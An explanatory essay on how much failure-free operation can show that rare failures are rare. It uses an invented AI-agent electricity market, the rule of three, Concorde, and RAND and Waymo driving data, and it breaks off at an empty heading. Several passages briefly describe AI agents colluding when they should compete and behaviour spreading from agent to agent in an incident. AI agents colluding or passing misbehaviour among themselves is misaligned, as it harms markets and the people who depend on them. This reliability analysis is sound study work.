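# How Much Operating Experience Can Show That Rare Failures Between AI Agents Are Rare

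## What has to be shown, and why does everyday operation not show it?

Operating experience is the record of how a system has behaved in use. Engineers and regulators rely on it to estimate how often aircraft, reactors and computer programs fail. It works well for failures that happen often enough to count, but poorly for failures so rare that none have been recorded. If a system has never had a disaster, it may be very safe, or it may not have run long enough for one to happen.

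That ambiguity now matters for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model running in a software loop, where it plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Companies are beginning to let their agents deal with other companies' agents. One reassuring argument is that agents from different developers have already interacted a great many times and no disaster has followed, so disasters between them must be rare.

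The premise is weaker than it sounds. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. They found that in mid-2026 few organisations connected their agents by design, though coding tools were an exception. In customer-facing systems, one agent typically handed a query to the next, and often only one was active at a time. But even with a much longer record, it would be unreliable to infer that failures are rare because no disaster has happened so far. Explaining why requires defining what counts as a failure and what "rare" means.

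### Failures between agents

An interaction failure is harm that arises from how two or more agents act together, though each may work acceptably alone. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on different driving conventions. One copy learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian rule of yielding to the left. Either rule works where everybody follows it. In simulated traffic, the mixed pair failed in 31 of 40 scenarios, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Testing either model only with copies of itself would miss this fault. Because the set-up was designed to produce a clash, the results don't show how often such clashes happen on real roads.

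Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination, a failure between agents with the same goal. They also describe conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should compete.

A good record for each agent separately is therefore weak evidence about the agents together. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) found that safety properties trained into a single model did not automatically carry over to a team of copies of that model, apparently in part because responsibility diffused across the team. The experiments covered only Anthropic's Claude models, so the size of the effect in other models is unknown. A position paper, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), makes the stronger claim that a system's safety depends more on how its agents are connected than on anything inside them. The narrower point,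 that some failures emerge from the interactions and belong to no individual agent, does not require that claim and also appears as a principle in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

A system-wide catastrophe is an interaction failure that affects the whole population of agents, or a whole market or region, as one event. If ten thousand agents fail in the same minute for the same reason, that counts as one catastrophe. Ten thousand agents running without incident for a day therefore do not provide ten thousand separate demonstrations that such a catastrophe will not happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that agents sharing a base model or tools may fail together, but adds that evidence of such failures in deployed systems remains limited.

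Agents have influenced each other in at least one large real incident. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) discusses this incident, in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and infers that the behaviour spread from agent to agent through the messages. The paper concludes that the safety of such a system depends on how the agents interact and how behaviour spreads among them, as well as on the agents themselves. A single incident cannot show how often behaviour spreads in this way, but it suggests that interaction failure is not a purely theoretical worry.

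### An invented electricity market

In a hypothetical electricity market, agents belonging to different firms buy and sell power for one region. They have a million interactions a day, where an interaction is one trade between two agents. Each agent follows a sensible rule to protect its owner, which is to withdraw all its offers and wait when prices stop making sense. If one agent withdraws, the others make up the missing supply, but if most withdraw within the same few minutes, supply no longer meets demand and the region blacks out.

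In this market, a mispriced trade is a small interaction failure, and the blackout is a system-wide catastrophe that could happen without any agent breaking its own rule. The market, the million trades and the blackout are invented, but the setting is less so. Hammond and colleagues name energy management among the likely near-term uses of groups of agents, and *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) already uses language models as bidders in simulated electricity auctions.

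### What a rate is a rate of

The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of operation in which a failure could have occurred, and a failure-free record is a stretch of exposure in which nobody observed a failure of the kind in question. The electricity market can have a failure-free record for blackouts even if it has many invoicing errors.

The unit of exposure should be chosen to suit the system, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A rate per hour suits a system that continuously controls something dangerous. For a safety system that acts only when something else goes wrong, such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown, the natural measure is the probability of failure per demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. Aircraft flight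 control runs continuously, but most of the danger is in take-off and landing, so Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour.

The obvious unit for agents is the interaction, but it can make the risk look smaller than it is. At a million interactions a day, a seemingly negligible rate of one blackout per billion interactions means one about every thousand days. The interaction may also be the wrong unit. A joint withdrawal depends on the state of the whole market, which thousands of trades in the same hour share, so it may be more accurate to count market-hours, or to count as demands the occasions when prices become erratic and the withdrawal rules come into play.

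A rate also applies to a particular set of conditions. The operational profile is the mix and frequency of situations that a system meets in use. For the market, this includes how often there are mild afternoons, cold evenings without wind, and days with a power line out of service. Littlewood (2000) points out in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another, and he knew of no method for testing a program in one environment and predicting its reliability in a different one. Two years of operation with mild winters are therefore weak evidence about the risk of blackouts in a hard winter.

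### Failures at a constant rate

Getting from a record to a rate takes an assumption about how failures arrive. The standard one is the Poisson process: failures arrive independently of one another, at a constant average rate, usually written λ. The system has no memory. A market that has gone five years without a blackout is neither overdue for one nor any safer than it was on its first day. If the market runs for an exposure T, the expected number of failures is λT, and the probability of seeing none at all is

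P(no failure in T) = e^(−λT).

A faulty program fails every time it receives the triggering input, but Littlewood argues that its failures can still be treated as random because nobody knows when its surroundings will next produce that input. Littlewood and Strigini consider the assumption plausible as long as the question concerns only the first failure, because complications such as one fault hiding another do not yet matter.

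A constant rate λ is a less secure assumption for AI agents, because developers replace models, new firms join and agents adapt to each other, and any of these can change λ. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lists base-rate data and stationary system dynamics (behaviour whose statistics stay the same over time) among what AI alignment research lacks. But a constant rate is the most favourable case for an argument from experience, since the past rate is then also the future rate. If a record without failures proves little under that assumption, it will seldom prove more when the rate drifts.

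### What a confidence bound says

Suppose the market has run for some exposure T without a blackout. For any assumed blackout rate, the formula gives the probability of seeing no blackouts over T. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. For n independent trials without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If the true rate were above the bound, more than 95% of stretches of that length would contain at least one blackout.

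The calculation behind the 95% bound starts from a supposed rate and works out how probable the record is. It doesn't show that the true rate lies below the bound with 95% probability, though many readers take it that way. Assigning a probability to the rate itself requires a prior, which is a statement of what one believed about the rate before seeing the record. Littlewood and Strigini find the classical reading of the bound "rather contrived" because it invokes a set of experiments that someone could hypothetically have performed.

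A high bound means that the record is too short to exclude a high failure rate. It is not an estimate of the rate, because a market that could never black out and a market with a serious hidden weakness would get the same bound from the same failure-free year. The bound applies only to the operational profile in which the record accumulated.

### Why the rare failure gives no warning

Everyday operation reveals common faults quickly. Suppose one firm's agent quotes prices per kilowatt-hour and another firm's agent reads them as prices per megawatt-hour, a unit a thousand times larger. At a million trades a day, the error shows up in an absurd invoice within minutes, and the developers fix it by evening.

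Littlewood explains that the faults in a program that cause failures often tend to appear first, so programmers remove them first and are left with faults that seldom cause failures. As a result, reliability grows with use, but the growth slows down. He reprints figures that Adams published in 1984 for large IBM systems, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

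If a blackout occurs on average once every thirty years, the operators have nothing to repair until it happens, unless a milder event foreshadows it. Under the Poisson assumption, the probability of ten years without a blackout is e^(−10/30), or about 72%, so the operators should expect a quiet decade even if the market has this defect. Over that decade they will have fixed the kilowatt-hour error and hundreds like it, and the daily count of faults will have dropped. Their confidence will have risen, but for reasons that have little to do with the risk of a joint withdrawal.

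The Space Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a vehicle before the Challenger accident in 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman described estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle that ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. He also found that people often accepted the argument that a risk was safe to take again because earlier flights had taken it without failure. But the probability of 24 flights without a loss was about 79% if the engineers were right and nearly 100% if the managers were, so the record could hardly show which estimate was right, even though they differed by a factor of 1,000.

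Learning from failures is a reasonable policy where no single failure does much harm. Paul Christiano's post *low stakes alignment* describes this setting, calling a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Mispriced trades are low-stakes in this sense, but a joint withdrawal is not, because a few minutes of decisions do all the harm before anyone can repair it. Average performance doesn't show whether such a failure is rare either. In the simulations by Lotfi and colleagues, the language-model bidders traded more electricity in the early rounds than the simpler bidders did. The invented market could do just as well on that measure until the minute its agents withdrew.

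### Safe, known to be safe, and fit to use

The argument from the clean record treats three separate questions as one: whether the system is safe, whether anyone can know that it is, and whether to use it.

Imagine two versions of the electricity market, one with a blackout every thirty years on average and the other with one every ten thousand. After five years, both will probably have no blackouts on record. The second market is reliable, but nobody can show that yet. Littlewood says that his limits apply to the reliability assessors can establish before deployment, and that engineers have built systems that later proved extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. They think even a team that built such a system would not know it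 had succeeded until after a very large amount of operational use. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* makes the same distinction for AI agents. It argues, from an admittedly simplified notion of danger, that complete verification is impossible, but it leaves open that people may build safe agents.

The decision to use a system depends on what it replaces and how much relies on it, as well as on the evidence for its reliability. Littlewood and Strigini note that human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable surgical robot could lower the risk to patients. They also report that, under British guidance for nuclear plants, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, which pushes designers towards separate and redundant protection. The electricity market could similarly keep reserve generators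 outside the agents' control, so that a joint withdrawal by the agents would not by itself cause a blackout.

Where no such backstop exists, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that the evidence for a safety claim should be stricter the more severe the harm it rules out. Littlewood and Strigini ask that any weighing of costs and benefits take into account that assessors can confirm only fairly low levels of reliability. The operators of the invented market would therefore weigh the savings from agent trading against the highest blackout rate that their evidence does not rule out.

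## How much failure-free operation does it take to bound a failure rate?

The rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. Similar calculations give the bound for other confidence levels and for records that contain failures.

### From a clean record to 3/n

Suppose a system goes through n independent trials and has the same unknown probability p of failing in each. It survives one trial with probability 1 − p, and all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. At the 95% bound, the probability of a clean record is 5%:

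(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. For example, ln(0.99) is −0.01005. Replacing ln(1 − p) with −p gives −np ≈ −2.996, so

p ≈ 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is therefore the natural logarithm of 20, rounded, and the 20 comes from 5% being one in twenty. In *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, Cook applies the rule to a proofreader who has read 20 pages and found no typos. The proofreader can put the chance of a typo on any given page below 3/20, or 15%. After 200 clean pages, the bound falls to 1.5%. It shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of pages but never reaches zero.

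For a system that runs continuously with failure rate λ, the Poisson probability of no failures in time T, e^(−λT), replaces (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, so the upper bound on the rate is about 3/T. The derivation doesn't need the approximation for ln(1 − p), so it works for a record of any length. If a market has run for 300 days without a blackout, the upper bound on its blackout rate is about one per 100 days.

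For separate trials, the rule of three (3/n) is a poor approximation only when n is small. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 26% after 10 clean trials, compared with 30% from 3/n. After 20 trials the exact bound is 14% and the approximation is 15%, and after 100 they are 2.95% and 3%. The rule of three is always slightly too high, so it errs on the cautious side. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for n above 30.

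The usual textbook confidence interval doesn't work when no failures have been observed. It takes the observed proportion of failures and adds a margin that depends on that proportion. With no failures, both are zero, so even ten clean trials would seem to prove perfect safety. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) advises clinical researchers to use the exact binomial calculation whenever they have seen few or no adverse events.

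### Surgeons with no deaths to report

The rule of three comes from medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) published it in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* under the title *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch and colleagues (1995), surgeons in Cologne, thought their profession needed a reminder of the rule because keyhole surgery was spreading quickly and surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths and sometimes no complications.

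Eypasch and colleagues collected well-known published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or the gallbladder. They looked for the complication these surgeons feared most, an injury to a major blood vessel that leaves the patient dead or without a limb. None of the series reported one, but the rule of three still gave upper bounds ranging from 4 in 1,000 operations, which corresponds to about 750 patients, to 12 in 100, which corresponds to about 25. The smaller series has a higher bound because it included fewer patients, which isn't evidence that its surgeons were more dangerous. One of the reports had called keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing an appendix, and Eypasch and colleagues considered such statements "premature or even irresponsible" when they rested on a single study.

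### Other confidence levels, and records with failures in them

The multiplier 3 belongs to 95% confidence and a record with no failures. For a clean record at another confidence level C, the multiplier is −ln(1 − C). If there have been failures, the multiplier m is the expected number of failures at which a record this good or better would have probability 1 − C. With one failure, "this good or better" means no failures or one, so at 95% confidence m solves

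e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05,

which gives 4.74.

*Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the American standards institute NIST, tabulates these multipliers up to 95% confidence. The 99% column below comes from the same formula. Dividing the multiplier by the exposure gives the upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

| Failures on record | 50% confidence | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
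| 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 1.68 | 3.89 | 4.74 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 5.32 | 6.30 | 8.41 |

With no failures observed, going from 95% to 99% confidence takes about 50% more exposure, while lowering the bound on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as much. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below one in a thousand takes 3,000 failure-free trials. For one in a million it takes 3 million, and for one in a billion, 3 billion. The same arithmetic produces RAND's figure of 275 million failure-free miles for self-driving cars.

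How long it takes to reach these numbers depends on the unit of exposure. At a million trades a day, the invented electricity market completes 3,000 trades in less than five minutes and 3 billion in about eight years. If the unit is an hour of market operation, even 3 million trials take more than 340 years.

Running several systems at once is another way to collect exposure quickly. NIST counts ten machines running for 100 hours each as equivalent to one running for 1,000 hours, provided the machines are similar and fail at a constant rate. The systems must also fail independently, and agents trading in the same market may not.

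STAT T&E COE (2013), a US defence test centre, describes a "three times rule" that is easy to confuse with the rule of three. Military testers run a system for three times the required average time between failures and accept it if it fails at most once. A drone that must average 100 hours between failures would fly for 300 hours. Unlike the rule of three, this rule allows one failure and gives 80% confidence rather than 95%. Its three comes from the multiplier for one failure at 80% confidence, which happens to be 2.99.

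### The chance that a good system passes

These multipliers protect people who rely on the system, because a system with a failure rate above the limit will usually fail the test. They protect the developer of a good system much less. Suppose the operators of the electricity market want to show that blackouts happen less than once in 30 years. At 95% confidence, they need 90 years without one. If the true rate is exactly one in 30 years, the market has only a 5% chance of passing. If the true rate is one in 300 years, ten times better, the expected number of blackouts during the test is 0.3, so the market has a 74% chance of passing (e^(−0.3)) and a 26% chance of failing by bad luck.

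Allowing one failure makes the test fairer, but it then has to be 58% longer than a failure-free test to give the same 95% confidence. This table compares the two tests.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing with no failure allowed | Chance of passing a longer test with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the limit | 5% | 5% |
| Half the limit | 22% | 31% |
| One fifth | 55% | 75% |
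| One tenth | 74% | 92% |
| One hundredth | 97% | 99.9% |

For a developer to have a 95% chance of passing the test when no failures are allowed, the system's true failure rate must be about 58 times lower than the limit. NIST makes the same point about factory equipment. To confirm an average of 200 hours between failures at 90% confidence, a manufacturer can run a 460-hour test that allows no failures or a 1,598-hour test that allows up to four. Both give the buyer the same assurance, but the shorter test is more likely to reject equipment that only just meets the requirement.

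A factory can tolerate four breakdowns during a test. Allowing even one blackout in a test of the electricity market is impractical, because the test would take 142 years and would mean accepting a real blackout. For catastrophic failures, assessors can usually use only a test that allows no failures, even though it has a high chance of rejecting a system that is good but not outstanding.

### Concorde before July 2000

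Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, flew passengers from 1976 without a crash until 25 July 2000, when an Air France Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a metal strip that had fallen from another airliner. The strip cut a tyre, a fuel tank ruptured and caught fire, and the aircraft crashed at Gonesse. Five days later, Phillips (2000) wrote in the *Washington Post* that, statistically, one accident had turned the safest aircraft in the world into the most dangerous. The statistic was hull losses (aircraft damaged beyond repair) per million flights.

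The official investigation report, BEA's *Accident on 25 July 2000 at La Patte d'Oie in Gonesse*, gives the exposure behind that statistic. By the day of the accident, the Concordes had together made about 84,000 flights and flown 235,000 hours. That is little flying for an airliner type; the Airbus A300 had made nearly 3.5 million flights.

On the morning of the Concorde accident, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 3/84,000, or about one hull loss in 28,000 flights. The clean record was good evidence against Concorde being very dangerous. If its true rate had been one crash in 10,000 flights, the chance of 84,000 flights without a crash would have been about one in 4,400.

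But the record couldn't show that Concorde was as safe as an ordinary jet. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2002) gives a rate of 1.18 accidents per million departures for scheduled passenger flights between 1992 and 2001, counting hull losses and fatal accidents. Concorde's upper bound was about 36 per million, or 30 times that average, though the comparison is rough because the period and the definition of an accident differ slightly. An aircraft with the average rate would have had a 91% chance of a clean record over 84,000 flights, and an aircraft ten times worse would still have had a 37% chance. Showing that Concorde was no worse than average would have taken about 2.5 million clean flights, or more than 700 years at the rate the fleet was flying.

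The crash moved Concorde from safest to most dangerous in the rankings Phillips described, but it changed the evidence much less. The simple estimate, hull losses divided by flights, rose from zero to 12 per million. The upper bound rose only from 36 to 56 per million, if the length of the record counts as fixed in advance. The crash also did not prove that Concorde was worse than other jets, because an aircraft with the average rate would have had about a 9% chance of at least one loss in that many flights. Both rankings depended on whether a short record included a single crash.

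The record is even shorter if we count only flights by the modified aircraft. Over the years, the manufacturers and airlines strengthened Concorde's wheels and tyres and changed its brake maintenance. The last of the main changes began in 1995, and the fleet made 17,261 flights from then until the accident. Those flights alone would have supported a bound of only about one hull loss in 5,800 flights.

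BEA found 57 well-documented tyre bursts or deflations in Concorde's history. Six led to punctured fuel tanks, but none caused a fire or ruptured a tank. Concorde had a tyre failure about once in 1,500 flights, compared with about once in 100,000 for the Airbus A340, though BEA thought the Airbus figure optimistic because airlines don't report every incident. There were enough tyre failures to show a difference in how often tyres failed, but too few hull losses to show a difference in how often the aircraft crashed.

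The tyres also show that a record far too short to confirm a low failure rate can still cast doubt on it. When Concorde was certified, the assessment put the rate of a double tyre burst below one in 10 million flying hours. Confirming that at 95% confidence would have taken 30 million hours without a double burst, more than a hundred times the 235,000 hours the fleet flew before the accident. In June 1979, on take-off from Washington, one tyre deflated and the tyre next to it burst. At the certified rate, the chance of at least one double burst in those 235,000 hours would have been about 2%. The manufacturer, Aérospatiale, then revised its assessment to between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million hours.

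### A worst case and a best guess

When no failures have been observed, the usual estimate of the failure rate is zero, which can be badly misleading when used in further calculations. *The First Positive* gives a medical example. A test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000 has produced no false positives in 13,000 tests. If the false-positive rate is zero, everyone who tests positive has the condition. If it is 1 in 13,000, only 4.9% of them do. If it is 3 in 13,000, the rule-of-three bound, only 1.7% do. We can't tell from the 13,000 tests which of these figures is closest to the truth.

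Quigley, Revie and Dawson (2013), in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, agree that zero is a poor estimate but object that 3/n is too pessimistic to replace it. They propose 0.4/n, because someone making a practical decision usually wants to know the likely risk as well as the worst case. This formula approximates an estimate that Quigley and Revie had derived earlier by minimizing the largest expected error. If a hospital has moved 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds and none has come to harm, the rule of three gives a bound of 3%, while their formula gives an estimate of 0.4%.

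PTC's *Zero Failure Calculations*, a manual for reliability software, notes that engineers often use the 50% bound, 0.69/n, as their estimate, and warns them to interpret it very carefully. Laplace's rule of succession gives 1/(n + 2), which assumes that every failure probability is equally likely before the trials begin. These formulas give very different results when applied to Concorde's clean record.

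| Method | Formula | Hull losses per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| Failures divided by flights | 0/n | 0 |
| Quigley and colleagues | 0.4/n | 4.8 |
| 50% bound | 0.69/n | 8.3 |
| Rule of succession | 1/(n + 2) | 11.9 |
| Rule of three | 3/n | 36 |

All five start from the same 84,000 flights. The three non-zero estimates differ by a factor of two and a half because each uses a different convention to pick one number from the range of rates consistent with the record. The rule of succession happens to match the rate observed after the crash, but one crash is too little evidence that it is the best of the three.

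An insurer covering hundreds of separate electricity markets needs an estimate, because its losses will depend on the average blackout rate, and using 3/n for every market would make the premiums far too high. A regulator deciding whether a region can depend on one particular market needs a bound, because it has to know how high the rate could be. Used as a bound, 0.4/n has only 33% confidence. A system whose true rate was exactly 0.4/n would produce a clean record two times out of three, so many systems with higher rates would produce one too.

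One of Quigley and colleagues' examples shows how using an estimate as a bound can mislead. A national audit has found that 1 in 100 deaths from sepsis was avoidable. A hospital changes how it manages such patients and then sees no preventable deaths among 50 of them. The rule of three gives a bound of 6%, so the hospital can't claim an improvement. Quigley and colleagues' formula gives 0.8%, which they read as suggesting that the risk has fallen. But if the risk were still 1%, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no preventable deaths among 50 patients. The formula gives an estimate below 1% after any run of more than 40 patients without a preventable death, whether or not the treatment has improved. The rule of three needs what Quigley and colleagues call "excessive amounts of data" because 50 patients are too few to show that the risk has fallen.

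A stronger objection of theirs is that pessimism compounds when an assessor multiplies several pessimistic bounds together. Suppose two independent safeguards must both fail for a disaster to happen, and each has worked 100 times without a failure. Multiplying their separate bounds of 3% gives a probability of about one in 1,100 that both fail, while calculating a single 95% bound for the pair gives about one in 4,400. An assessor can avoid the problem by calculating the bound once, at the end, for the event that matters. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* also warns that conservative 95% bounds can backfire in later calculations. It recommends carrying the whole range of plausible rates through to the decision, which requires a prior.

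## How did RAND reach billions of miles, and what has driverless mileage shown since?

The rule of three gives the least experience that could bound a failure rate, because it assumes that no failures occur. Self-driving cars will be in fatal crashes even if they drive much better than people, and regulators mostly want to know whether they are safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American policy research organisation RAND, that comparing their death rates would take billions of miles of driving.

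At the time, Google's fleet of 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles since 2009. The cars had been in 11 crashes, two of which injured someone and none of which killed anyone. An earlier study had found that this was too little driving to compare injuries or deaths with those from human driving.

### The human benchmark

Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death in about 92 million miles. Kalra and Paddock took this rate as their benchmark, written H below.

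By the rule of three, a fleet must drive about 3/H miles without a death, or 275 million miles, to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than H. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, 64 million miles would be enough.

### Measuring the death rate

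A bound gives only a ceiling. To estimate the rate itself, a fleet has to drive far enough for people to die. If x people die in n miles, the estimate is x/n. Under the Poisson assumption, chance moves the count by roughly √x, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96√x deaths on either side of x. As a fraction of x, that margin is 1.96/√x. Setting it to 20% gives

x = (1.96 / 0.20)² ≈ 96 deaths.

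At the human death rate, the fleet of 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths, which would take 400 years. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of deaths, so a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have to drive twice as far. Narrowing the margin of error from 20% to 5% takes 16 times as many deaths, or about 140 billion miles at the human rate.

### Showing that a fleet is safer than people

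Suppose a fleet is in fact 20% safer than human drivers, with a death rate λ of 0.872 per 100 million miles. To demonstrate this, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate has to fall below H. Kalra and Paddock calculate the distance as

n = λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))² ≈ 5 billion miles.

The multiplier is 1.645 rather than 1.96 because only an error in one direction matters here.

Human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over that distance, and the fleet would cause 43 on average. The fleet passes the test if it causes about 43 deaths or fewer. Since 43 is also its average, it has only about a 50% chance of passing, even though it is safer. Statisticians call this chance of detecting a real difference the power of the test.

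To raise the power to 80%, Kalra and Paddock add a second term:

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))² ≈ 11 billion miles.

Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the fleet about 99. The fleet now passes with about 107 deaths or fewer, so it can have a few more than expected and still pass. The 100 cars would need 518 years to drive that far. Low power can also do harm, because a safer fleet that fails the test may stay off the roads while people keep dying in ordinary crashes.

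The distance depends heavily on how much safer the fleet is. If A is the improvement, so that λ = (1 − A)H, the formula becomes

n = ((1 − A) / A²) × (1.645 + 0.842)² / H.

The gap between the two expected death counts grows in proportion to the miles driven, but random variation grows only with the square root of the miles. Halving the improvement halves the gap at any given mileage, so detecting it takes roughly four times as many miles.

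| True improvement on human drivers | Miles needed (95% confidence, 80% power) |
|---|---|
| 30% | 4.4 billion |
| 20% | 11 billion |
| 10% | 51 billion |
| 5% | 215 billion |

Large safety improvements take far fewer miles to demonstrate, but the formula is unreliable for them because it uses an approximation that needs about 30 deaths or more. For a fleet 90% safer than people, it gives 70 million miles, but even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. A test that allows one death takes 435 million miles, and a fleet 90% safer than people would usually pass it. The billions of miles in RAND's report therefore apply to cars that are modestly safer than people.

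Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so they need much less driving.

| What the miles would show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
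| Rate 20% below the human rate, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock call their figures optimistic because the calculation treats the human rate as exactly known. One year's deaths give only an estimate of that rate, and many injuries and crashes go unreported. The human rate also fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved, so after decades of testing, a fleet could be compared with a human rate that was out of date. A shorter test could be enough if regulators required only that self-driving cars be no more than slightly worse than human drivers, and the cars were in fact better.

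### Waymo's 271 million miles

RAND's imaginary fleet of 100 cars was larger than any known fleet in 2016. Google's project has since become Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis. Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, nearly ten times the pace of RAND's fleet.

Waymo had driven 127 million driverless miles by the end of September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo (2026) reported more than 170 million by the end of December and, in its next update, more than 220 million by the end of March 2026. Waymo's safety page now lists 271.3 million through June 2026, across Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

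Waymo compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It takes human crashes from police reports, keeps only those involving passenger vehicles on surface streets (roads other than freeways), and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. A Waymo researcher told Turnbull (2026), in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, that the company knows exactly when and where its own cars drove but has no such record for human drivers. For example, Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage is available only as an annual average.

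The percentages and differences that Waymo publishes imply roughly these counts:

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

With only three crashes, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is 7.75, still far below the 58 for human drivers. At that bound, Waymo's cars would have 87% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, provided the human figure is right. Even if that figure were off by a good deal, Waymo's cars would still have fewer.

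Statistical power depends on the kind of crash, as Waymo's record in Atlanta shows. By March 2026 Waymo had driven only about 5.4 million miles there, but that was enough to show a statistically significant 86% reduction in injury crashes. Waymo estimated that human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes causing serious injury or death over the same distance. Its cars had none, but a fleet no better than human drivers would have had a 30% chance of matching that record.

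### A comparison by the insurers' institute

Waymo produced its own figures and has an interest in the result, although it publishes its data and has put its methods through peer review. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Their preprint covers crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo's driverless cars drove about 50 million miles.

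The main difficulty was counting the same kind of crash for robotaxis and human drivers. Federal rules made robotaxi companies report even slight scrapes, while people fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal records of crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies. After removing duplicates and incidents that didn't belong, such as those on private property, they had 736. They read the account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes, including 64 that involved a driverless Waymo.

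Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The results varied by city, with Waymo's rate 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it was based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles.

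The judgement about police reports is subjective, but Teoh and colleagues resolved every uncertain case against the robotaxis. They also worry that the robotaxis and human drivers faced different driving conditions. The San Francisco region in their human data includes Oakland, where Waymo didn't operate during the study. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. This suggests that Waymo drove more on slow streets, but no mileage figures exist to correct for it. Also, 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside, so fewer people could have been injured.

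None of these problems seems large enough to explain a gap of two-thirds, and Waymo reached a similar conclusion by a different method. There is now good evidence that Waymo's cars, on the streets where they have driven, have fewer injury crashes than the average human driver. Teoh and colleagues add that this doesn't by itself mean the cars are safe, because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. The result also doesn't carry over to other companies or to cities Waymo hasn't entered.

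### Deaths in 271 million miles

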